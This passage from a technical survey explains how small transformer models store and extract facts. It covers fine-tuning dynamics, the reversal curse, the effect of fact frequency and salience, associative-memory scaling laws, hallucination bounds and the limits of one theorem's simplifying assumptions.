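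### Too many steps

Fine-tuning also raises the practised answers in the direction of the format token. In the example, "Warsaw" gained 0.49 in this direction, slightly more than the templates lost. This part of the change does not depend on Curie, so it makes "Warsaw" a more likely answer to every question.

At first the effect is harmless. The "Warsaw" neurons have a negative weight along Noether's name, so on the question about her they start far below the point where they become active. Their input, expressed as a score, rises from −6 before fine-tuning to −2.3 after the first step. It then grows more slowly, because the growth is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to answers other than "Warsaw" on Curie's own question. But after roughly a hundred more steps of the same size, "Warsaw", "Ulm" and "Kiel" all score higher than "Erlangen". The network then names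 a wrong city for Noether, which is much closer to what people normally mean by a hallucination than the template it produced before fine-tuning.

In the general proof, each step adds at most about $|R|\ln d/(\lambda\beta N_f)$ to a practised answer along the format token. At this rate, the gain would be as large as the subject-answer links stored in pre-training after $\beta N_f/|R|$ steps, so the guarantee covers only slightly fewer steps, of order $d^{-0.01}\beta N_f/|R|$.

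Fine-tuning on more questions widens the range of step sizes that give the right answer. If the fine-tuning set contained only Curie's question, a single step would give the right answer for Noether only if $\eta_f\lambda^2/m$ was between 3.05 and 3.18. Below that range, "was born in" would still score highest, and above it, "Warsaw" would. With all three questions, any value from 4.6 to 9.5 works. Curie's question alone would not help with Bohr at any step size, because Curie never appeared with "is a native of", so that template would keep almost its full score.

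Xu and Chen observed the same pattern in training. Accuracy on unseen questions could fall again after many steps, so they recommend stopping early. In their experiments on artificial data, they ran 2,000 fine-tuning steps and searched for the number of steps that generalised best. The accuracies they report are therefore from the network's best step, which a fixed training schedule could miss.

### The reversed question

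Every question so far contains the subject, and the model must supply the answer. In a reversed question, the model is given "Warsaw" and must supply "Curie". Language models are often bad at this. A model that learned "A is B" may not produce A when given B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

Xu and Chen's network would fail on the input "Warsaw, format token" because all the scores are close to zero. A city always comes at the end of its sentence, so it is never part of an input in pre-training, and no neuron learns a weight along "Warsaw". The "Curie" neurons add nothing either, because the training pairs leave out the prediction of the subject.

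Fine-tuning on other reversed questions does not fix this. Training on "Ulm → Einstein" and "Kiel → Planck" creates links for those two pairs and makes "Einstein" and "Planck" more likely after the format token in general. In the forward direction, fine-tuning could help retrieve Noether's birthplace because the right link already existed and a template was interfering. Here it could suppress every competitor and still not retrieve "Curie", because pre-training never formed the link from "Warsaw".

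*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, analyses the same failure in a simpler bilinear model and in one-layer transformers. In the bilinear model, a single matrix $\Theta$ determines the score $x^{\top}\Theta\,y$ of token $y$ after token $x$. The training set contains $n$ pairs in the forward direction and the reversals of all but one of them. As in the fine-tuning on Ulm and Kiel, the model is trained on many reversals and tested on one that was left out.

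Zhu and colleagues trace the failure to an asymmetry in the weights. If the tokens' vectors are at right angles, "Curie → Warsaw" and "Warsaw → Curie" correspond to different entries of the matrix, and a training step on the first doesn't change the second. If the vectors overlap slightly, training on other pairs also changes the second entry, and much of the proof shows that these changes stay small. A model could avoid the problem if something forced the two entries to be equal, but ordinary next-token training does not.

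### A relation that has to be inferred

Suppressing templates is not enough if the network stores several facts about each person. If the pre-training text also includes where people died, "Noether" activates both "Erlangen", where she was born, and "Bryn Mawr", where she died. Fine-tuning on other people's birthplaces lowers the scores of the tokens that the network wrongly scores highly on those questions. "Bryn Mawr" is not one of them, so it would still score as high as "Erlangen". Something in the prompt also has to select the relation.

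*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) points out that the prompts in earlier experiments name the relation explicitly, as in "What is [subject]'s city of birth?", and studies prompts that only imply it through examples. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* analyses how a one-layer network learns to handle such prompts. It also allows different relations to share answers, which makes the examples less informative about which relation is meant.

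This model stores its facts in a fixed MLP with three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. One neuron responds to the subject and relation and outputs the answer, another responds to the subject and answer and outputs the relation, and the third responds to the answer and relation and outputs the subject. The MLP can answer reversed questions because its designers put the reversed links in by hand. Each neuron squares its input, so it responds disproportionately strongly when both of its tokens are present.

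Given the prompt "Einstein, Princeton, Bohr, Copenhagen, Noether", the network first outputs the relation, place of death. It then appends the relation to the prompt and outputs "Bryn Mawr". During fine-tuning, the network only has to learn how much attention to give each position.

Let $\alpha$ be the attention on a token, or zero if the token is not in the prompt. The score of relation $r$ in the first step is

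$$\sum_s \bigl(\alpha_s + \alpha_{r(s)}\bigr)^2,$$

where $r(s)$ is the answer that the relation assigns to subject $s$. The paper assumes that each relation matches every subject with a different answer and uses all the answers. The squares of the individual attention values then add up to the same total for every relation, and only the products $2\alpha_s\alpha_{r(s)}$ make a difference.

Suppose that the network also knows a relation "visited", which leads from Einstein to Copenhagen and from Bohr to Princeton. Let attention be $u$ on each token of the first example and $v$ on each token of the second. The products add up to $2(u^2+v^2)$ for place of death and to $4uv$ for "visited". The difference is

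$$2(u-v)^2.$$

If both examples get the same attention, the two relations tie, even though only one fits the prompt. With $u = 0.4$ and $v = 0.1$, place of death scores 0.34 and the other relation scores 0.16. The network therefore has to attend equally to the two tokens within an example but unequally to the two examples. It also has to attend little to Noether at this stage, because some other relation might link her to Princeton or Copenhagen.

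The paper proves that fine-tuning finds this pattern, which it calls pairwise attention. Both examples initially get the same attention, and the slope of $(u-v)^2$ is zero when $u = v$, so gradient descent alone could get stuck at the start. The training procedure in the theorem therefore takes one large step, shifts the weights slightly at random, and then takes smaller steps, which can enlarge the difference in attention created by the shift.

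The second step resembles an ordinary question that names its relation. If the relation token puts all its attention on Noether, the MLP receives the sum of the Noether and relation vectors. The neuron that matches both vectors outputs $2^2 = 4$ for "Bryn Mawr". Every other answer gets 1 from a neuron that matches only Noether and 1 from a neuron that matches only the relation, so it scores 2.

The theorem guarantees at least 99% accuracy after fine-tuning on a number of prompts that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the experiments, eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy. Xu and Chen's network needs more fine-tuning because the neurons of every template have to be corrected. Here, fine-tuning adjusts only 13 attention weights, one for each position in the two steps, and every fact uses the same weights.

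Two features of the setup make the task easier than it would be for a real model. During fine-tuning, the network receives the correct relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, the version in the theorem could get at most a third of the answers right. The analysis also restricts the first output to relations and the second to answers, which removes the kind of competitor that Xu and Chen's fine-tuning has to suppress. Some other simplifications matter less. For example, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* reports that pairwise attention also appears in experiments where a pre-trained MLP replaces the hand-built one.

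## Frequent facts and rare facts

A fact can be frequent in three senses. It may appear in many different wordings, the training text may repeat it many times, or it may be popular, meaning that it makes up a large share of all the facts in the text. If a text mentions Marie Curie's birthplace only in a hundred copies of "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the fact has many repetitions but only one wording. Popularity is relative to the size of the text, so a fact that fills one sentence in a thousand is repeated 10 times in a text of 10,000 sentences and 10,000 times in a text of ten million. The three usually rise together in real text, so experiments on it rarely separate them.

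### What the number of wordings changes

In Xu and Chen's theorem, a frequent fact has $K$ wordings and a rare fact has one. A frequent fact therefore also occurs $K$ times as often in the training set, and at first its weights grow $K$ times as fast. In the small instance, where $K = 2$, the step that strengthens the link between "Curie" and "Warsaw" by 0.69 strengthens the link between "Noether" and "Erlangen" by only 0.34. The theorem does not track this difference because it treats $K$ as a constant. In their experiments, Xu and Chen remove the difference by multiplying the gradients of rare facts by $K$, so that frequent facts do not dominate. With this correction, both links in the example would grow by 0.69.

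After the correction, a rare fact differs from a frequent one only in how many templates it appeared with. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a network learns a fact more slowly, or stores it more weakly, when the text rarely repeats it. Even without the correction, every step of gradient descent in this model uses the whole training set, so a network that trains for 10,000 steps processes Noether's single sentence 10,000 times. Large language models process most of their training text roughly once.

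Within these limits, the theorem implies that the network acquires both kinds of fact. The guarantee on the loss is weaker for rare facts because it applies to the average over all completions. With $K = 5$ and equally many frequent and rare facts, only a sixth of the completions concern rare facts. For $\kappa = 0.01$, the bound allows 2.4% of all completions to be wrong. If all these errors were on rare facts, the network would get 14% of the rare facts wrong. But the lower limit on the link between subject and answer holds for every fact.

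The network can also answer questions about rare facts after fine-tuning on frequent ones, as it did for Noether. The mechanism even makes rare facts easier to extract than frequent ones, because fine-tuning has to suppress only "was born in" for Noether, but both "hails from" and "is a native of" for Einstein. Suppose that an uncovered template always outscores the right city, and that fine-tuning has covered 27 of 30 templates. The network can then answer 90% of the questions about rare facts, but only 57% of the unpractised questions about frequent facts with five templates each. Real language models are usually worse at obscure facts, so this model must leave out whatever makes them hard.

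Rare facts are less useful as fine-tuning examples because a question about Noether lowers the score of only one template, while a question about Curie lowers the scores of two. With 30 templates, 30 questions about facts with five templates each cover 99.6% of the templates on average, while 30 questions about rare facts cover 64%. The total reduction in scores is no smaller for rare facts. The network initially gives "was born in" a probability of 77% on Noether's question, compared with 44% for each of the two templates on Curie's, so Noether's question lowers its one template's score more strongly. With enough questions, rare facts would also cover every template. This comparison extends the mechanism beyond the theorem, which draws the fine-tuning questions only from frequent facts.

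### Repetition in an associative memory

For the effect of repetition itself, one has to turn to a simpler network that consists of a single matrix. Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, analyse how gradient descent trains such a matrix when each input $x$ occurs with its own probability $p(x)$. In the simplest case there are two possible answers, and all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Let $m$ be the right answer's margin over the wrong one. If the weights start at zero and the steps are infinitely small, the margin after training time $t$ satisfies

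$$m + e^{m} = 1 + 2\,p(x)\,t.$$

The table compares a fact that makes up 10% of the data with one that makes up 0.1%.

| Training time | Margin, 10% fact | Margin, 0.1% fact | Probability of the right answer, 10% fact | Probability of the right answer, 0.1% fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 95% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 7.60 | 2.90 | 99.95% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.21 | 7.60 | 99.9995% | 99.95% |

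At first the margins are proportional to the frequencies. Later, the frequent fact produces almost no gradient because the network already predicts it well, and the gap between the margins settles at $\ln 100 = 4.6$. The rare fact takes a hundred times as long to reach any given margin, but its margin is positive from the start. So with orthogonal vectors, frequency affects the network's confidence but not which answer it ranks first.

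If the vectors overlap, a frequent fact can push a rare one the wrong way. Take two inputs with different answers, frequencies of 75% and 25%, and a dot product of $\rho = 0.95$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the rare fact's margin by

$$\Delta m_{\text{rare}} = 2\eta\left(\frac{p_{\text{rare}}}{1+e^{m_{\text{rare}}}} - \rho\,\frac{p_{\text{freq}}}{1+e^{m_{\text{freq}}}}\right).$$

With both margins at zero and $\eta = 1$, this is $2\,(0.125 - 0.356) = -0.46$. After six steps, the probability of the rare fact's right answer drops from 50% to 29%, and it takes about 50 steps to get back above 50%. It recovers because the frequent fact's gradient shrinks as its own margin grows. Both answers end up right because the matrix has enough dimensions to separate the two inputs. When there are more inputs than dimensions, Cabannes and colleagues find that the competition can permanently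 erase most of the associations.

How much a matrix loses when it is too small depends on how skewed the data are. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, assume that frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $x$-th most common fact has probability proportional to $x^{-z}$. Their matrix is the same sum of products as in Nichani and colleagues' simplest theorem, but with each fact's product multiplied by a strength $q(x)$.

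The error is the probability of a wrong answer when a fact is drawn from the same distribution. A wrong answer can have two causes: either the fact never occurred among the $T$ training examples, or it did occur but other facts interfere with it. For the best choice of strengths, and apart from constants and logarithms,

$$\text{error} \approx T^{-(1-1/z)} + d^{-(z-1)}.$$

For $z = 2$ this becomes $T^{-1/2} + d^{-1}$. Halving the first term takes four times as much data, and halving the second takes twice as many dimensions, which means four times as many weights.

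To achieve this, the matrix has to store roughly the $d$ most common facts equally strongly and leave out the rest. If it stores every fact in proportion to its frequency instead, the second term becomes $d^{-(z-1)/(2z)}$, or $d^{-1/4}$ for $z = 2$. The reason is that a fact survives the interference only if its strength, relative to the strongest facts, is above about $1/\sqrt d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ the threshold is 1/100, and $x^{-2}$ is above it only for the ten most common facts, while equal storage keeps about 10,000. (The limit is about $d$ and not $d^2$ because many facts share an answer here.)

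Gradient descent produces strengths between these two extremes. One step on a large batch stores each fact in proportion to its frequency. For training on one example at a time, the same paper approximates the strength after $n$ repetitions by starting from zero and applying the following update $n$ times, where $M$ is the number of possible answers:

$$q \;\leftarrow\; q + \frac{\eta}{1 + e^{q}/M}.$$

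With $M = 5$ and a learning rate of 10, one repetition gives a strength of 8.3 and a hundred repetitions give 9.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred repetitions give about a hundred times the strength of one. Large steps therefore help the matrix store rare facts, but if the matrix is too small, they can also erase facts stored earlier.

The optimiser also affects how rare facts are learned. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) studies Muon, which rescales the gradient matrix so that all its independent directions have the same size. If the vectors are nearly orthogonal, each fact has roughly its own direction, so Muon takes about as large a step for a rare fact as for a frequent one. Multiplying the gradients of rare facts by $K$, as in Xu and Chen's experiments, has a similar effect.

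*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to large language models. It assumes that a topic's signal grows as a power of its frequency, and that a model can recall the topic if the signal exceeds one over the square root of the model's capacity. The share of topics that a model recalls should then grow as a power of its number of parameters. The paper notes that its measurements determine only combinations of the assumed exponents, so they cannot confirm the individual assumptions. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) adds that similar power laws can come from different statistical or computational limits. A good fit to a power law is therefore weak evidence that interference between memories makes models forget rare facts.

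### Poorly stored facts and attention to the subject

Repetition during pre-training can also affect what a network learns from fine-tuning. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* examines this in a one-layer network with a single attention head and no MLP. Each relation has its own format token, which replaces the relation in questions. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan define the salience of a fact as

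$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^{\top} W_V\, \phi(s),$$

the score that the subject alone gives to the right answer. The link between "Curie" and "Warsaw" plays the same role in Xu and Chen's network. Ghosal and colleagues prove that in a single pass through the training data, salience is at least a constant times the number of repetitions. The proof requires the weights to stay bounded and the subject not to appear too often with other relations.

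During fine-tuning, the format token acquires scores of its own. If many of the questions about occupations have the answer "actor", the token comes to favour "actor" whoever the subject is. The network can then reach the right answer on these questions through the subject or through the format token, and the gradient moves attention towards whichever of them helps more. The change in attention on the subject is proportional to

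$$s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}},$$

where each term measures how much the loss would fall if that token had more influence. If neither token favours a wrong answer, the difference equals $(1-f)(S-P)$, where $f$ is the current probability of the right answer and $P$ is the score that the format token gives it. With $P = 1$, a question about a famous actor with a salience of 4 increases the attention on the subject. A question about an obscure actor with a salience of 0.5 reduces it. Because every question about an occupation ends in the same format token, the obscure actor also draws attention away from all other subjects.

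Suppose the network now has to name the occupation of a physicist, and let $w$ be the attention on the subject. "Physicist" scores $wS$ and "actor" scores $(1-w)P$. With $P = 1$, a well-known physicist with $S = 4$ needs more than 20% of the attention, and a lesser-known one with $S = 1.5$ needs more than 40%. If fine-tuning lowers the attention from 50% to 30%, the network still answers correctly for the first but outputs "actor" for the second. The second fact is still in the value matrix, but the attention on the subject is too low to retrieve it. Fine-tuning on well-known facts should therefore be better even when the goal is mainly to retrieve obscure ones. The theorem only establishes the direction of one gradient step, not the course of a whole fine-tuning run.

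In a simulation where the popularity of subjects followed Zipf's law, fine-tuning on the most popular subjects improved accuracy by 10% compared with fine-tuning on the least popular. A more skewed distribution widened the gap, and longer pre-training narrowed it. The gap appeared even when the network could complete every fact in its original wording, so it was not due to facts that pre-training had failed to store at all.

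Ghosal and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that popular facts have more useful answers. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, a collection of questions about subjects of varying popularity, and kept only those with the most common answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"). They split these questions in half by the popularity of the subject, fine-tuned on each half separately, and tested on questions with other answers.

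| Fine-tuning questions | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 20.1% |
| Less popular half | 37.4% |
| More popular half | 44.5% |

Fine-tuning on either half gave similar results on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap grew as the test included less popular ones. The salience argument predicts this pattern, which would be odd if popular examples helped only because they resembled the test questions. Llama-7B also placed more attention on the subject's tokens when fine-tuned on popular subjects.

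The researchers found a similar pattern for history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They measured familiarity by the pre-trained model's loss. Llama-7B's accuracy was 61.4% after fine-tuning on the more familiar half of the questions, 55.6% after the less familiar half and 58.8% after both. Coverage of the templates cannot by itself explain why adding the less familiar questions lowered accuracy, because extra questions cannot reduce the number of templates that the fine-tuning set covers.

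### How to tell coverage from salience

Xu and Chen report a related result for Llama-3.2-1B, a pre-trained model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on questions about capitals and found that its answers exactly matched the right ones 26.36% of the time after fine-tuning on frequent facts and 20.93% after fine-tuning on rare ones. They regard the result as support for their theory, but "frequent" here refers to places whose Wikipedia pages have many views. Page views measure a place's popularity, not the number of wordings in which the pre-training text gave its capital. A popular place probably appears in more wordings and also more often, so salience could explain the result as well as coverage could.

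The two explanations place the failure in different parts of the network. When coverage is too low, the MLP still favours some templates, while attention on the subject stays near one half. When the fine-tuning facts have low salience, attention shifts away from the subject, and the network gives a common answer to the relation. The attention measurements in Llama-7B support the second explanation for that experiment, but low coverage may also have contributed, since nobody can count the covered templates there.

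An experiment that separates them would have to control both wording and repetition, which requires pre-training on invented people. One could divide these people into four groups:

| Group | Wordings per fact | Repetitions of each wording | Total repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 20 |

One would then fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group and test all the copies on the same remaining people. Groups B and D should do best if coverage matters most, and C and D if salience does. The fine-tuning sets must be small, because with many questions even groups A and C would cover every template. With 30 templates and 30 questions, facts with one wording cover 64% of the templates on average, and facts with four wordings cover 99%.

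However, varied wording can itself increase salience. In Xu and Chen's network, with attention split evenly between subject and template, each completion adds 0.5 to the answer's weights along the subject for every 1.5 along the template. If the template is always the same, its weight soon makes the completion nearly certain, and learning stops. Ignoring $\lambda$ and all other facts, a score of 10 then corresponds to a weight of 2 along the subject. If four templates alternate, each template's weight stays smaller, and the same score corresponds to a weight of 6.2 along the subject. Group B could thus beat group A because of salience alone. One would have to measure each group's salience and adjust the number of repetitions until a group with one wording matched a group with four. Any remaining difference could then be due to coverage.

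### Measured learning curves

These accounts differ on whether frequent facts help a network learn rare ones, crowd them out or have no effect on them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, measured the effect in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million weights outside its embeddings. They trained it on biographies of invented people, with six facts about each person, and tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. Because they never repeated a biography, a person who appeared more often also appeared in more combinations of wordings.

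The model learned in three phases. First, it learned which answers are common for each type of fact. Its performance then stayed on a plateau, at the level of an ideal model with no information about individual people. Finally, it learned who was born where. The first two phases resemble a stage that Nichani and colleagues proved their simplified network goes through, when its answers depend only on the relation. With twice as many people, the plateau lasted almost twice as long. Each person then appears half as often, so the model seems to need a roughly fixed number of biographies per person to leave the plateau.

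During the plateau, the model was learning where to direct its attention. When the experimenters trained a new model using attention patterns from one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. This supports the order in Xu and Chen's proof, where attention settles before the MLP stores the facts. It doesn't support the speed in the proof, where attention needs only two steps.

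Zucchet and colleagues then made some people more common than others, with the $i$-th person's probability proportional to $i^{-a}$. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest for $a$ between 0.6 and 0.8. Their explanation is that a few common people are enough to train the attention patterns, which then also work for rare people. After the plateau the skew becomes a disadvantage, because the model is slowest to learn the people it sees least. Training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone gave a short plateau without the later disadvantage, and improved the final result further. The single-matrix models capture only the disadvantage, because they have no attention patterns that could be learned from frequent facts and reused for rare ones.

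When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on entirely new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Attention patterns hardly changed, and the researchers reproduced the main effects in a small MLP without attention, so the new facts probably overwrote old ones in the MLP. They saw no collapse when they fine-tuned on people from the pre-training data. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, the harm came from attention, and the simulation used only facts that the network had already seen.

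### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as their model began to learn about individual people, it gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argue that some errors of this kind follow from statistics, whatever the network's architecture. For instance, a model cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts, so it can only guess if the training text does not contain the date.

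The earlier paper's result, as restated in *Innovation* (2026), is that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the missing mass, the probability that the next fact in the same kind of text never occurred in training. A model is calibrated if statements to which it gives a certain total probability occur with about that probability in real text. The result assumes that false statements far outnumber true ones and that nothing marks an unseen statement as true.

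The share of training sentences whose facts occur exactly once is a good estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next fact is new. This is because if one removes a random sentence from the training text, its fact is new to the remaining text only if no other sentence states it. If a fifth of the sentences about birthdays give a birthday that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent a birthday about a fifth of the times it states one. The missing mass is also the first term in the error formula for an associative memory. With $z = 2$ and 10,000 training examples, it is about 0.7%, and about 70 facts occur exactly once.

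The count of facts seen once serves only to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. The bound would be the same even if a network had memorised every fact it saw once, which the rare facts in Xu and Chen's theorem show is possible. Xu and Chen ask only about facts that occurred in pre-training, so the missing mass in their tests is zero and every wrong answer is a failure of storage or extraction. The overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues measured is another source of error. Their model could have matched the baseline on unseen people by giving each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency, but it favoured particular wrong answers.

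## What the simplifications leave out

Xu and Chen can follow every weight through training because they simplify the network, the language and the training procedure. Some of their assumptions only shorten the proof. Others remove constraints on real models, such as limited storage, and several probably make questions harder for their network to answer than for a real model.

### How many dimensions the theorem needs

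The proof has to keep attention almost still while the MLP learns. Each training step moves the attention scores less when the embedding dimension $d$ is large, so Xu and Chen require

$$d \ge C\,\frac{mN(N+|R|)^2}{\lambda^2},$$

where $C$ is a large constant they do not specify. A further lower limit on $d$ is negligible when there are many facts.

The learning rate of the first stage contains another, less visible requirement. It must satisfy

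$$C_1\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{\lambda\, d^{1/4}} \;\le\; \eta_1 \;\le\; C_2\frac{m\ln d}{\lambda^2}.$$

Below the lower limit, the second training step does not push attention far enough away from the context. A suitable learning rate exists only if the lower limit is no larger than the upper one, which means that

$$d\,(\ln d)^4 \ge C_3\,\frac{\lambda^4 n^2}{m^2}.$$

The two conditions on $d$ pull in opposite directions. A larger value of $\lambda^2/m$ relaxes the first and tightens the second. Squaring the first and multiplying it by the second cancels both $\lambda$ and $m$:

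$$d^3(\ln d)^4 \ge C_4\,n^2N^6.$$

Since there are at least $3N$ training pairs, $d$ must grow at least as fast as $N^{8/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for any choice of $\lambda$ and $m$. This follows from Xu and Chen's two conditions, though they do not state it. The true exponent may be 3, because the constant in their convergence proof holds only if $\lambda$ is at most about $2\sqrt m$, and the first condition then requires $d$ to grow like $N^3$.

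If all constants were 1, storing 1,000 facts would require about five million dimensions. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 that Xu and Chen use in their experiments has 768, which would be enough for about two dozen facts. The constants are unknown, so these numbers are only illustrative, but whatever the constants are, doubling the number of facts multiplies the required dimension by about six.

Storage is never scarce in such a network. A single matrix with five million rows and columns could hold roughly 500 billion random pairs, according to the threshold that Barnfield and colleagues proved, and the network in the theorem has to hold only 1,000 facts. The theorem therefore does not cover a model that has to give up some facts to keep others. The single-matrix models of Cabannes and colleagues lose rare facts only in that situation.

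The condition is sufficient for the proof, but training may work under a much weaker one. With 1,000 facts and random 50-dimensional embeddings, Xu and Chen's simplified network answered 99% of the test questions correctly after fine-tuning, and a standard one-layer network answered all of them.

This test is easier than it seems. By their description, they drew half of the 5,000 sentences for fine-tuning and turned the other half into test questions. Each person's five sentences all produce the same question, because the question leaves out the template. A test question is therefore new only if none of the person's other four sentences was used for fine-tuning, which happens about once in sixteen cases. If they followed this procedure literally, the new questions concern only about 31 people. At 99% accuracy, the network must still have answered at least 84% of the new questions correctly,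 so the experiment does show extraction, though from a small sample.

### Vectors that overlap

Orthogonal embeddings ensure that a training step on one person leaves the weights along every other person's name unchanged. Most of the proof depends on this, and Xu and Chen leave random embeddings to future work. Capacity results for overlapping vectors don't show whether training finds the right weights.

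*Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies that question for a simpler task. Each of $N$ tokens has its own answer. A training sequence has $L$ tokens drawn at random, one of which carries a marker vector, and the network has to output the marked token's answer. The marker stands for a flag that earlier layers of a deeper network might have attached. All embeddings are random and have fewer than $N$ dimensions.

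The analysis covers three steps of gradient descent on $n$ sequences. The first is a small step for the value matrix, the second a large step for the merged key-query matrix, and the third a large step for the value matrix again. For a network without an MLP, recall becomes almost perfect if

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left\{N,\; \frac{N^{2/3}L^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}}\right\},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ means that constants and logarithms are left out. The first term is the storage a matrix needs for $N$ pairs. The second is the price of learning which token to attend to. For 10,000 tokens, the formula gives the following dimensions:

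| Sequence length | Training sequences | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 464 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is a limiting case, because the theorem requires sequences shorter than the vocabulary. In that case, the random vectors need as many dimensions as orthogonal ones, so they no longer save space. Ten times as much data removes the entire extra requirement for sequences of 1,000 tokens.

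Longer sequences make learning much harder because attention starts out uniform, so the marked token gets only a $1/L$ share. This dilutes the useful signal once when the value matrix learns the answers and again when the attention weights learn from the value matrix. The signal shrinks to about $1/(NL^2)$, while overlaps between ordinary tokens add noise. The difficulty lies in finding the marked token rather than in storing the fact, since learning the answer is a standard linear problem once attention has found the token. Xu and Chen's language avoids this difficulty because its distracting token is always the same.

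When Vural and colleagues ran the three steps on sequences about as long as the vocabulary, $d^2$ had to grow like $N^{2.02}$ with roughly $N\log N$ sequences and like $N^{1.42}$ with $N^{1.5}$ sequences. The theory predicts an exponent of about 1.3 for the larger data set. They measured this growth where the network got 10% to 15% of answers right, far below the near-perfect recall in the theorem.

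They also prove a lower bound on the number of sequences needed by methods that access the data only through noisy statistics of the untrained attention, and regard it as evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable. But up to logarithmic factors, the bound never exceeds $N$ sequences, and any learner needs about that many for every token to appear once, so the bound does not show that learning from long sequences requires more than that.

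Longer training improves the exponent. With the Adam optimiser, the exponent after one pass through the data was close to the prediction for three steps, and after 16 passes it was near the best possible value. Smaller batches also helped. Large language models process most of their text only about once, so the first-pass result may be more relevant to them.

If training can also change the embeddings, the embeddings themselves may store the facts, as Ravfogel and colleagues found. Neither paper includes a later stage of fine-tuning on questions, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning still has to cover every template when the vectors overlap.

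### Merged and fixed matrices

Xu and Chen merge the key and query matrices, omit the value matrix and fix the second MLP matrix, so the first MLP matrix is the only trained matrix between the embeddings and the scores.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, show that the number of consecutive trained matrices can determine what a network infers. Their training data give the city where each person lives and, for some people, the language they speak. In these data, everyone who lives in Paris speaks French. The network was tested on whether it could name the language of people for whom the data give only the city. A one-layer network without an MLP passed when its output and value matrices were trained separately, but failed when a single matrix replaced them.

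The two networks can compute exactly the same functions, so the difference must come from training. A small example shows how. Suppose that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and that the data mention only Alice's language. The network has to fill in this table of weights:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | ? |

Gradient descent on a single matrix normally tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 3 if the missing entry is 0 and 4 if it is 1, so the entry stays at 0 and the network learns nothing about Raul's language. With two matrices, Huang and colleagues find that training tends towards a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is low for matrices with a simple structure. This norm is 2.24 if the entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so the network predicts that Raul speaks French.

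The same tendency produces false conclusions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, each with between 7 and 9 billion weights, on invented people and paired unrelated facts, such as a sport and a kind of music. For each of five pairs, the training data included both facts for about 20% of the people and only the first fact for the rest. The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model assigned to each. A model that could only distinguish the five candidates of the right kind would place the expected answer at rank 2 on average, counting from 0. The average rank was better than 2 in 17 of 20 combinations of model and invented association. For real cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13.

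This result does not count directly against Xu and Chen's merged key-query matrix, because both of Huang and colleagues' networks use the same merger. However, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training separate key and query matrices also led towards a small nuclear norm. More importantly, Xu and Chen's network cannot complete a table in this way, because no two trained matrices are applied one after the other. It can memorise that Raul lives in Paris, but has no tendency to derive anything else from that. Extraction is similar in form to Huang and colleagues' test, because every fact appears as a sentence but only some appear as questions. A network with more trained matrices might therefore have another way to transfer to new questions, which the theorem does not describe.

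The requirement to cover every template depends on the fixed second MLP matrix, which gives each template its own group of neurons, so fine-tuning has to suppress each template separately. In a standard network, wordings that occur in the same places tend to have similar output vectors, and lowering the score of one also lowers the others. Suppose that the output vectors of "was born in" and "is a native of" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. A step that lowers the first score by 4 then lowers the second by about 3.2. In the small instance, that would be enough to bring "is a native of" below "Copenhagen" on the question about Bohr, although Curie's question never involved that template. The cited experiments do not test this reasoning, but if it is right, fine-tuning a real model needs to cover only groups of similar wordings.

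### What the artificial language cannot express

Without positional encodings, the network cannot represent facts that depend on word order. For example, if each country and each phrase is one token, "Brazil beat Italy and the trophy went to" and "Italy beat Brazil and the trophy went to" contain the same tokens and end with the same one. Attention gives each token the same weight in both, so the MLP receives the same vector and the network predicts the same winner. If both sentences are equally common in the training text, the network can at best give each country a probability of 50%. This problem doesn't arise in the artificial language, because all its sentences have the same order.

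*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* adds word order back to the model by appending a position vector to each token's embedding. But the model's MLP contains the facts from the start, so there is still no proof that one network can learn the facts, use word order and distinguish several relations.

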